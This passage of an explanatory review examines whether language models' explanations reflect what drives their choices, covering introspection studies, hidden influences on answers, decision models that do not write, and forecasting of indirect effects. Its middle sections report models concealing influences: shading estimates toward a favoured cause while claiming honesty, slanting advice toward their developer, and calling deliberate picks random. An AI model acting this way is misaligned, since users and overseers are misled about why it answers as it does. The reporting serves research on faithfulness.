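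The researchers then asked the models, in new conversations, how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind the models' choices, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was close to 0 for the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, so common sense can't explain the result.

Training made the models' reports more accurate. After the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters, the correlation on the other half rose to about 0.75. The training also helped the models report weights that nobody had taught them. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

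A model can learn to choose well before it can explain its choices. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of several sizes. All of them learned to apply the weights, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report them. In another run, that model already chose well after 1,000 training steps, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. After 3,000 steps, the correlation was 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

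A correct report could still be a lucky guess, so Atkinson and colleagues also compared the parts of the network that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. The average similarity was 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others, which suggests that the accurate models' reports and choices had a common cause. But the two groups' scores overlapped too much for the method to show whether a particular model's reports are accurate.

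Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models were introspecting, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) supports that caution. It reexamined experiments in which models seemed to predict measurements of their own internal activity, and found that simple classifiers given only the input text did about as well. How a model produces its reports matters even to a user who only wants them to be accurate. A model that merely describes what most people care about will be wrong when its own priorities are unusual, which is when the user most needs to know them.

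Explanations can be useful even when they are incomplete. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that other models predicted a model's behavior better when they could read its explanations. The improvement ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

### Influences that models leave out

In these experiments, researchers asked about attributes that were already under consideration. A model's explanation may also omit an influence. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that features added to a prompt could shift a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. Chen and colleagues found the same problem in reasoning models in 2025. *Thought Branches* (2025) explains that a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question can change how often a model picks each option even if its written reasoning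 never mentions the hint.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) repeated this kind of test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using misleading hints such as a professor's supposed opinion. The models followed a hint to a wrong answer in 10,506 cases. In 11.8% of these, they mentioned the hint in neither their reasoning nor their answer. The final answer by itself omitted the hint more than half the time.

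Arcuschin and colleagues searched for such influences in seven models' decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They had a language model suggest factors that might matter, then created pairs of applications that differed in one factor. They reported a factor only if it reliably shifted decisions and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. In hiring, the factors included gender, names associated with Black applicants, and the ability to speak Spanish. The effects were only about three to five percentage points, too small to notice in a single decision but large enough to affect many people if a company screens thousands of applicants. When a factor was reported for one model but not for another, it was usually because the other model had cited it.

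### A bet about giraffes

Recent models often ignore planted hints, so *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's own values could influence its answers instead. In one test, the user asked for the most accurate possible estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In other runs, the researchers swapped the causes. They set the threshold at the model's median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half the time.

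Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that helped the good cause about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million in its reasoning, then moved to 52.6 million, 48 million and 41 million before settling on 36 million. At 48 million it wrote, "that's my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed". A Qwen model's estimate was also biased, but the model disclosed why, writing in its reasoning that it should aim for the side that helped the good cause.

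Other tests were closer to ordinary advice than the bet was. In one, a user with an interesting job had an offer of better-paid but duller work and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. Claude Fable 5 was more likely to cite a paper on how employees can make their own jobs more meaningful when the offer came from its developer, Anthropic. It cited the paper in 50% of those answers, compared with 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The user would get a slanted selection even if every paper listed were real and relevant.

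In another test, the researchers asked models to choose between two leisure activities at random. GPT-5.5 tended to choose activities it had rated highly in separate conversations, with a correlation of 0.82. When it could use a clock as a source of random digits, the correlation was still 0.53, because the model often decided what the digits meant after seeing them. When it had a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14.

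Betley and colleagues warn against using these results to rank models. They developed most of the tests on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse than it would on a neutral set. A model that shows no bias may also have no preference between the outcomes. For most commercial models, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, but Claude Opus 4.8 almost never acknowledged the influence in its full reasoning on the bet either.

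It is unclear why a model would deny a bias that its answers show. It may be trying to be accurate but unable to tell that it is failing. Or training may have penalized admissions of bias, teaching the model to leave them out. The first explanation fits the random choices less well, because models sometimes deliberately picked their favorite in their reasoning and then told the user the choice was random.

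### Principles in general and choices in particular

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied the distinction to language models. They asked models general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then presented specific cases. They measured how much the probability of following a principle changed between the two. The average change was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

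Some of these gaps are not contradictions. One general question asked whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and the model then had to choose a partner while playing a character. A model can believe that most people put looks first and still choose differently for one person. In another case, the number of people the car would hit by swerving rose from one to two, which is a relevant change. The questions about gender stereotypes are also hard to interpret, because even a model that opposed stereotypes had to refer to a nurse as "she" or "he". Only its pattern of answers over many occupations could show that it avoided stereotypes.

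The reasons a model gives can also depend on when it gives them. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave dozens of models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. They asked for reasons before the decision in some prompts and after it in others. They scored the reasons from −1 (all appealing to duties and rules) to 1 (all appealing to consequences). The average was 0.05 for reasons given before the decision and 0.23 for those given after it.

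Whether models reasoned or decided first affected their decisions as well as their reasons. When the groups differed in size, models that reasoned first saved the larger one 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those that decided first. Because the different reasons often accompanied different choices, they don't by themselves show that the models decided for one reason and defended the decision with another. Still, it is odd that models that decided first appealed more to consequences, since they saved the larger group less often. Samway and colleagues also found that reasons given before the decision generally had a stronger relationship with how often a model saved the larger group, which suggests that explanations given afterward are a poorer guide to what the model will do.

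### People and their own reasons

People misreport their reasons too. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often invent plausible explanations for their own behavior without realizing it. More recent work suggests that people's explanations are more accurate than that, at least for choices between options with several attributes. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) reports average correlations of 0.57 to 0.86, depending on the study, between the weights people said they used and the weights that best fitted their choices. A group of decision scientists had predicted that people would do substantially worse. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly described the whole method they had used to choose.

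By that standard, the GPT-4o models were slightly below the human range before Plunkett and colleagues trained them to report their weights and within it afterward. The comparison is rough because the people reported on their own choices, while the models reported on weights they had learned for fictional characters.

A model's account of its reasons is easier to check than a person's. Someone who has just rejected a loan application will remember it when a nearly identical one arrives, and may repeat the decision to seem consistent. A model in a new conversation usually has no memory of the first application. A bank could therefore give the model the same application hundreds of times with one detail changed, and compare the decisions with the reasons the model gave.

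## Whether written reasoning improves the choice

The reasoning a model writes before answering could improve its choice even if the model's account of its reasons is unreliable. The written reasoning could play three roles, and researchers can look for each by removing or altering the text.

| Role of the text | If researchers remove it | If researchers alter it |
|---|---|---|
| It computes the choice | The choice often changes or gets worse | The choice follows the altered steps |
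| It justifies a choice already made | The choice stays the same | The choice may stay the same, or the model may defer to the new text |
| The model ignores it | The choice stays the same | The choice stays the same |

One has to compare the text with the choice to tell a justification from reasoning that the model ignores, because removing the text can't distinguish them. A justification supports the option the model picks, whereas a model that ignores its reasoning may argue for one option and pick another.

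### Removing and altering the text

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) applies both tests to five small models. The models answered four kinds of yes/no question, such as whether a statement about sports was plausible and whether a conclusion followed from its premises. When the researchers replaced the reasoning behind correct answers with three dots, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. On most tasks, a simple probe could also predict the final answer from activations recorded before the model had written anything.

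The probe predicted answers to logic problems less well, and writing out the steps raised one model's accuracy on them from 65% to 90%. The same model can therefore work out its answer in text on one task and justify an answer it had already reached on another.

A model's written justification can be false. When researchers pushed a model's activations toward the wrong answer to a sports question, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and based its conclusion on that claim.

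Tests that alter the written reasoning are harder to interpret. All five models changed more than half of their answers when given misleading reasoning about whether a historical statement contained an anachronism, although they had hardly needed their own reasoning on that task. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models that read a finished piece of reasoning tend to repeat whatever answer it states, so a test that alters the steps but not the stated answer can make the steps look less important than they were.

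Reasoning models seem to rely on their text more, at least for part of it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied problems on which reasoning had clearly helped three such models. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. On average, the models settled on their final answer nearer the middle of the text than the end, and often went on to write doubts and checks that did not change it. Altering a fifth of the numbers before that point left one model's answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the altered numbers came after it.

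*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when a model navigated a small maze with a locked door. The model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. When the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model chose the move favored by that reasoning, so the text did affect its choice.

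### Risky choices

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared how 20 models and 360 Americans chose between gambles. Their reference was an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the higher expected payoff. Among the leading models, the choices of those trained to reason correlated with the reference at 0.86 to 1. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people. The human figure is probably so low because the researchers picked gambles that tend to bring out human departures from expected payoff.

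The reasoning models also chose almost the same way when the researchers swapped the order of the options or described gains as losses. The conversational models were more sensitive to both changes than the people were.

Some versions described a gamble in words, such as a 70% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of nothing. Others listed 20 or 100 past results, such as 15 payments of $100 and 5 of nothing. When given lists, every leading model moved away from the reference. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only a little, but the conversational models changed a lot, as did most of the smaller open models, including those trained to reason. People moved slightly toward the reference.

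Part of this gap may be reasonable, because a short list can misrepresent the true odds by chance. In the example, $100 came up 75% of the time instead of 70%. Still, the result matters for advice, because people usually know past outcomes but not the exact odds.

Reasoning models are also trained differently, so the study doesn't show that writing alone makes the difference. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to the reference, but asking for a mathematical one often moved them back. Among open models from the same family, the versions trained for mathematical reasoning consistently behaved like the leading reasoning models, so training probably matters more than a request to show the working. The study also used only three basic pairs of gambles. The highest expected payoff is not always the best choice, as with Bernoulli's lottery ticket.

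### Knowing the right choice and making another

In a bandit task, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. After each choice, it sees only the reward from the option it picked. It can explore by trying options it knows little about, or exploit by taking the best one so far. Exploring may bring a lower reward now but lead to better choices later.

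Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Gemma 2 models this task in the form of colored buttons. They asked the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out a standard rule that scores each button by its average reward plus a bonus for having been tried rarely, then calculate the scores and press the highest-scoring button.

The model's reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it made a greedy choice, pressing the highest-scoring button it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%). Schmied and colleagues call this failure to act on correct reasoning the knowing-doing gap.

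Written reasoning did help the two larger models explore more options. With ten buttons and 50 turns, they tried about 65% of the buttons when they reasoned in writing, but only 25% when they didn't.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller models, rewarding reasoning that led to high-scoring choices. Both models scored higher, and the smallest explored 12% more of the buttons. Adding a bonus for pressing untried buttons during training raised the share explored from 50% to 70%. The same training without written reasoning barely brought the smallest model up to the level it had reached with reasoning before training.

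A much simpler fix, making the models try every button once at the start, helped the most. With it, the largest model performed almost as well as the standard rule. That model could evidently use information about the buttons but was poor at deciding to collect it.

In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025; ICML 2026), Harris and Slivkins tested exploring and exploiting separately. To test exploiting, they gave models a record of past rewards and asked which button was best. GPT-5-mini was always right when it only had to find the button with the highest average. When the best button also depended on numbers shown on a screen, the GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4 models of similar size, but no model did as well as linear regression, a basic statistical method. Written reasoning sometimes made the choices worse. With summarized records, GPT-4 chose correctly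 about 80% to 90% of the time when it answered directly, and about 60% to 85% when it reasoned step by step.

To test exploration, they asked models to pick a few promising candidates from a huge set, then let a standard bandit algorithm choose among them. The algorithm earned an average of 735 points over 1,000 rounds with ten films suggested by a small model, compared with 570 with ten random films. This is consistent with the button experiment, because a model can use its knowledge of films to suggest good ones, but color labels give it no information about which button is better.

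Models newer than Gemma 2 (2024) can also identify a problem and then respond badly. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), four models ran an importer's stock orders for 26 simulated weeks. Before each order, they had to write down what they thought was happening. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, such as a congested port, usually within a week. Yet two of the four had higher costs than a simple rule that always restocked to the same level and ignored warning signs. Those two ran out of stock least often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly, but their records suggest that they misjudged how much each problem was worth spending on and paid too much for protection.

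Models can also fail to act on what they know by not making a choice. In the cancer cases in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), models sometimes listed an acceptable treatment in their reasoning but then asked for more information instead of recommending it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did this less than others, but only because it was readier to recommend a treatment, often the wrong one.

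### Models that choose without writing

In autumn 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a decision model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of options and writes no text. OpenAI, Microsoft and several open-source projects offer similar systems. Companies use them for quick, frequent choices, such as whether to pass a customer to a human.

An ordinary language model can do the same job. Its input contains the case, the question and the options, labeled A, B, C and so on. In a single pass through the network, the model calculates a score for every word or part of a word that could come next. Normally it would pick one and continue writing. A decision model keeps only the scores for the option labels and converts them into probabilities. If option *k* has score *z*<sub>k</sub>, its probability is

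*e*<sup>*z*<sub>k</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> *e*<sup>*z*<sub>j</sub></sup>,

where the sum covers all the options. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

TypeSafe says Jev has a specialized design but has not published it. However, *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) found that open language models performed about as well with no extra training, and *General Decision Models* (2026) likewise got within a few points of Jev. In *Large Decision Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model with 27 billion parameters and no training on such decisions reached 97% of the accuracy it had after that training. On many tasks, then, a model has most of what it needs to choose well before it writes anything.

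### Results by type of task

In *System1-Arena*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models the same decisions, drawn from 268 public sources. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Jev, GPT-6 Sol with reasoning turned off, and Claude Opus 5.5 at its lowest reasoning setting, as it always reasons.

| Type of task | Jev | GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning | Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
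| Safety and moderation | 86.7 | 90.7 | 86.2 |
| Retrieval | 77.0 | 77.6 | 78.8 |
| Dialogue | 73.2 | 75.7 | 76.5 |
| Text classification | 73.0 | 78.0 | 79.7 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 81.9 | 84.6 | 91.6 |
| Code | 65.9 | 74.2 | 82.0 |
| Structured data | 78.7 | 87.9 | 95.2 |
| Forecasting | 44.1 | 53.3 | 61.6 |
| All 87 tasks | 72.6 | 77.4 | 81.1 |

Jev came within four points of Opus on safety, retrieval and dialogue, at about one two-hundredth of the cost. It was at least 16 points behind on code, structured data and forecasting. Reasoning can't account for the whole difference, because GPT-6 Sol beat Jev on all of these tasks without reasoning. Opus and Sol may be stronger models.

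Turning reasoning on and off in the same model is a fairer test. With up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6%, but its average confidence rose from 81% to 97%, so its probabilities became less reliable overall. Very short reasoning could reduce accuracy, which fell from 69.7% to 56.3% in one model with a limit of 128 tokens. *Broken Chains* (2026) found a larger drop on competition mathematics, where a Gemini model solved 67% of problems with no reasoning but 17% when the researchers cut its reasoning short.

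Decision models can choose well without writing an explanation, so a fluent explanation is not evidence that writing it improved the choice. Leaving out the explanation also removes the risk that good writing will make a bad choice look better. But a user who receives only a probability has no stated facts to check, and can't notice that the model misread the case. Tests of decision models also rely on reference answers, which personal tradeoffs don't have.

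### Adding an irrelevant option

The threshold rule requires a probability for each option that doesn't depend on which other options are on the list. If a bank's system gives "lost card" twice the probability of "stolen card" for a message, adding "exchange rates" to the list should not change that ratio. Decision theorists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested whether adding an option changes the odds Jev assigns between existing ones. They publicly committed to their hypotheses and methods, then sent almost 300,000 requests. They started with the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third. Every kind of added option shifted the odds between the original two, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7 when both had been plausible. Even adding a news topic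 that received almost no probability shifted the odds. With 255 options, the typical shift was a factor of almost three.

Adding an unrelated, random or similar option changed Jev's top choice in 5% to 6% of the banking questions, and adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer changed it in 15%. Ordinary variation probably explains some of these changes, since Jev often gives slightly different answers to identical requests. Adding one option barely changed overall accuracy. The problem is more serious for an organization that acts whenever a probability passes a fixed threshold, because adding options could push a case across that threshold.

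Asking a separate yes/no question about each option almost eliminated the effect, but picking the option with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate. Comparing the options seems to help Jev choose, even though it makes each probability depend on the list.

### Where reasoning still helps

*Large Decision Models* reports that a 27-billion-parameter model was 6 to 9 points more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered in one pass. The gains were largest on dates and numerical comparisons, where three models scored 56% to 66% in one pass and 98% to 100% with reasoning. Reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy in judging whether one statement follows from another.

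In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested when a single pass stops being enough. They gave Jev a log of people joining and leaving projects. It could always find what had happened to someone on a particular day. But when it had to work out which projects the person belonged to after 16 changes, its accuracy fell to between 53% and 80%, depending on the length of the log. It made no mistakes once the researchers deleted the entries about other people, so its difficulty was in separating the 16 changes from similar records rather than in combining them.

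When the log ended with a summary that left out the latest change, Jev also usually repeated the summary's outdated answer, even though the log itself included the change. When asked to check summaries on logs of up to 8,000 tokens, Jev rejected 70% of the outdated ones, while a Qwen model that reasoned in writing rejected 95%.

On more realistic decisions, Yang and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how many tokens the Qwen model needed to reach the answer. Jev was right on 99% of the problems that took Qwen fewer than 250 tokens but only 50% of those that took it more than 4,000. Yang and colleagues had dropped the problems that Qwen usually got wrong, which makes reasoning look somewhat better than it is but doesn't explain why Jev's accuracy fell so steeply.

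A decision model can handle the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a model that reasons. In *Large Decision Models*, this typically kept 92% of the accuracy gained from reasoning while generating 27% to 58% as much text. It works only if the decision model is unsure when it is wrong. Jev's confidence was a good indicator of mistakes it made while tracking the log, but almost useless for detecting mistakes it picked up from an outdated summary. A system that relied on confidence would therefore often fail to send cases with outdated summaries to the reasoning model.

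## Whether models foresee indirect effects

In most of the tests so far, the prompt stated the consequences of each option, or at least how bad each mistake would be. People who ask for advice usually want the model to work out the consequences itself, including indirect effects.

Suppose the clinic that opens for longer starts with 100 appointments a week, 100 new patients a week who each ask for one, and 400 people already waiting. The longer hours add 20 appointments a week. If demand stays the same, the waiting list shrinks by 20 people a week and disappears after 20 weeks. But if the shorter waits draw in ten more patients a week, they use half of the added appointments, and clearing the list takes 40 weeks.

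| Weeks since the change | Waiting, if nobody responds | Waiting, if 10 more come each week | Waiting, if 10 more come each week from week 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 10 | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| 20 | 0 | 200 | 80 |
| 30 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A language model might well write that waits will fall and that shorter waits may attract more patients. That prediction fits both of the last two columns because it leaves out how many people will come and when. If people take three months to hear about the shorter waits, the first 12 weeks will look the same as if nobody were going to respond, which can mislead even a careful manager.

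A list of effects can also leave out the direction of the feedback. The extra patients counteract the original change (balancing feedback). But patients who get treatment sooner may need fewer repeat visits, which would free more appointments and shorten the wait further (reinforcing feedback). From an answer that mentions both possibilities, the manager can't tell whether the waiting list will shrink faster or slower than the simple calculation predicts.

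The manager could ask a model to forecast how long the list will be in June. Predicting what the extra appointments would change is harder, because the model has to compare June with the extra appointments to June without them. To get that comparison right, it usually also has to predict how other people will respond, such as how many people who now stay at home would come.

### Forecasting what will happen

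Forecasts are the easiest of these predictions to score, because we can wait and see what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

(*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

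A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. That forecaster's Brier score is 0.21, and lower scores are better. Another forecaster gives 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one. This forecaster is poorly calibrated, because it always rains after a 90% forecast, but has a Brier score of 0.01.

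Metaculus regularly compares professional forecasters with bots that use language models to research and answer questions about future events. In summer 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question on the site's own scale (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 1.25 points in the spring and by 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still each scored higher than every bot. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professional team, so the near tie applies only to the best bots.

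De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that on August 20, 2026, a bot was in first place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and machines, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes a similar result on another benchmark, where the comparison is with people who have exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments.

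The leading systems are usually specialized for forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general assistants about six months behind them.

Real events happen only once, so a single outcome reveals little about whether 2% or 10% was the better forecast. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by using simulated worlds. They saved each world at some point, described it to 24 language models, then replayed it from there 1,000 times with different random numbers. They used the share of replays in which an event occurred as its true probability.

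In a city-building game, researchers selected events with a true probability of at most 5%. These events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less. An adviser that overestimates the probability of unlikely events would recommend too many precautions, even if it weighed the stakes perfectly.

Lee and colleagues also asked the models for the value that a quantity had only a 25% chance of exceeding. The models often set this value too low. In a strategy game about competing civilizations, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded it 55.8% of the time. For historical US measles cases, outcomes exceeded it 82.3% of the time at 20 weeks. Epidemics and expanding civilizations both grow through reinforcing feedback, so the models may have underestimated how far that growth would go, though the test doesn't isolate the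 cause. The researchers also ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where they could, which probably made the forecasts worse.

### Why a good forecaster can give bad advice

In a hypothetical group of 100 clinics, half are in growing towns and half are in stable ones. Adding staff shortens the wait at every clinic, but managers mostly add staff where the queues are long.

| | Clinics that added staff | Average wait with added staff | Average wait without |
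|---|---|---|---|
| Growing towns | 40 of 50 | 6 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Stable towns | 10 of 50 | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| All towns | 50 of 100 | 5.2 weeks | 4.0 weeks |

A forecaster who knew only that a clinic had added staff should predict a wait of 5.2 weeks, longer than at clinics that had not. But a manager who concluded that extra staff cause long waits, and so cut staff, would make patients wait even longer. Statisticians write P(*Y* | *X*) for the probability of *Y* among cases where *X* happens to be true, and P(*Y* | do(*X*)) for the probability of *Y* if someone makes *X* true. Tournament questions almost always test the first, but a decision depends on the second.

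In an example from Alexander, voters may elect the Democrats because the economy is already bad, and the economy may then stay bad. A forecaster could correctly predict that a Democratic victory and a weak economy will go together without knowing whether the victory would do any harm.

One remedy is to split the question. In the table, asking about growing and stable towns separately gives the right answer, because staff shorten the wait in both. Alexander suggests that AI could do this with ten variables by forecasting all 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person. At least one company already tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. Splitting the question can also fail if the forecaster leaves out the variable that matters.

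Specialized forecasting models, which predict sequences of numbers rather than text, can get better at forecasting without getting better at predicting the effects of an action. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) compared how well such models forecast store sales with how well they predicted the effect of changing prices. More data improved the forecasts, but it improved the predicted effects only when prices did not respond to demand. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) tested models on two physical systems whose controls were set at random. When the controls changed, the models' forecasts changed only a fifth to a half as much as they should have. In separate tests, simple probes could recover much of the true effect from two models' internal activations, even though their forecasts did not reflect it.

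Language models may do better. In *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), which simulates how real systems respond to changed conditions, the leading language models had the highest overall scores. But every model's skill dropped sharply on futures the benchmark classifies as novel.

### Predicting the results of experiments

A randomized experiment measures what an action changes, because researchers assign treatments at random. Asking a model to predict the results therefore tests whether it can predict effects.

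*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with 105,165 American participants. GPT-4 simulated how different Americans would respond to each version of an experiment's material, and the researchers calculated the predicted effects from its answers. These predictions correlated at 0.85 with the 476 real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), GPT-4 also did well on unpublished studies, so it had not simply memorized the results.

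However, a high correlation doesn't mean the predicted effects are the right size. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, predictions of 5, 10 and 15 have a correlation of 1 with the true effects. Those predictions would be enough to choose the best message, but not to decide whether any of them was worth paying for. Simulated answers can also look realistic without giving the right effects, a concern raised in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026).

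Training on earlier experiments can improve a model's predictions of how people will respond. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training data, their best model, with 14 billion parameters, matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than before the training and 13% better than GPT-4o. The improvement was 71% when the training data included other conditions of the same study. An organization that has run a few experiments of its own may therefore get much better predictions than one that asks about an unfamiliar setting.

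### Right direction, wrong size

Many tests of causal reasoning give a model a small diagram of causes, with probabilities, and ask it to calculate an effect. These tests check whether the model can follow the rules of causal inference, but the clinic's manager has no such diagram. Lee and colleagues' simulations are closer to the manager's situation because the models had to work out the effect from a description of the world.

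In the civilization game, the models made a forecast, then were given one true fact about what happened later and forecast again. Where the fact made a real difference, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they judged the size of the change so poorly that, over all 400 questions, the new forecasts were on average no more accurate than the old ones.

Much of the models' remaining error came from their initial forecasts. Lee and colleagues scored each forecast by its squared distance from the true probability, and the models averaged 0.119 after learning the fact. A forecaster who started from the correct initial probability and ignored the fact would have scored 0.015.

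These questions were about facts that happened to be true, not about actions. To test predictions about the effects of an action, the researchers simulated an epidemic among 5,000 people. They told the models how the disease had spread over the first 20 days. They also told them that 25%, 50% or 90% of people would then receive a vaccine that cuts the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%. The models had to predict the number of new infections by day 40 and by day 60.

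The vaccine's benefit depends on feedback. In the simulated regions, each infected person would infect between 1.8 and 3.9 others on average if everyone were susceptible. Vaccinating 90% of people cuts that number by about 86%, so even the highest value, 3.9, falls to 0.57. Each group of infected people then infects a smaller group, and the epidemic dies out. Vaccinating 25% cuts the number by only 24%, so even the lowest value, 1.8, falls only to about 1.4, and the epidemic can keep growing for a while.

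All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, but their average error was about three times as large at 25% coverage as at 90%. Some of that difference arises because hardly anyone falls ill at 90% coverage, which leaves less room for error. The difference also fits the pattern in the civilization game, because a model needs to know little more than the direction of the vaccine's effect at 90% coverage, but at 25% it has to estimate how much the disease still spreads.

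For the same regions without a vaccine, the researchers also made forecasts from the information the models had received, using the standard textbook equations for an epidemic, in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. The equations were more accurate than 17 of the 24 models. Those models could therefore have made better forecasts from the same information, and the equations were almost certainly in their training data. The seven models that were more accurate than the equations were mostly among the most capable.

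Progress on these questions may lag behind progress on ordinary forecasts. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which are about what will happen if something else does. The researchers Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought models were still behind the best human forecasters.

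### Data shaped by past decisions

Models also give indirect advice by writing programs that organizations use to make predictions. For example, a child-welfare hotline that has to decide which calls to investigate may want a program that estimates how likely a child is to be referred again if nobody intervenes.

The hotline can't learn that directly from its records, because past investigations changed what happened. Suppose children in group A have a 60% chance of another referral without help and a 20% chance with it. The hotline has helped 90% of them, so 24% are referred again. Children in group B have a 30% chance without help, and the hotline has never helped any of them. A program trained on all the records would rank group B as the greater risk, although children in group A are twice as likely to be referred again without help. If the hotline followed the program, it would stop helping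 group A, where help had worked.

The simplest remedy is to train only on the records of children who received no help. This gives the right answer if the records include everything that influenced both the past decisions and the outcomes, and if some children of every kind went without help.

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write such programs for child welfare, a health program for patients with complex needs, and job training. The five newer models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The researchers only described the data in some requests, and in others also explained plainly how the help affected outcomes and when the organization would use the predictions.

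| | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models: right code without the account | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Newer models: right code without the account | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Newer models: named the problem but left it out of the code | 57% | 40% | 14% |
| Older models: right code with the account | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Newer models: right code with the account | 100% | 99% | 99% |

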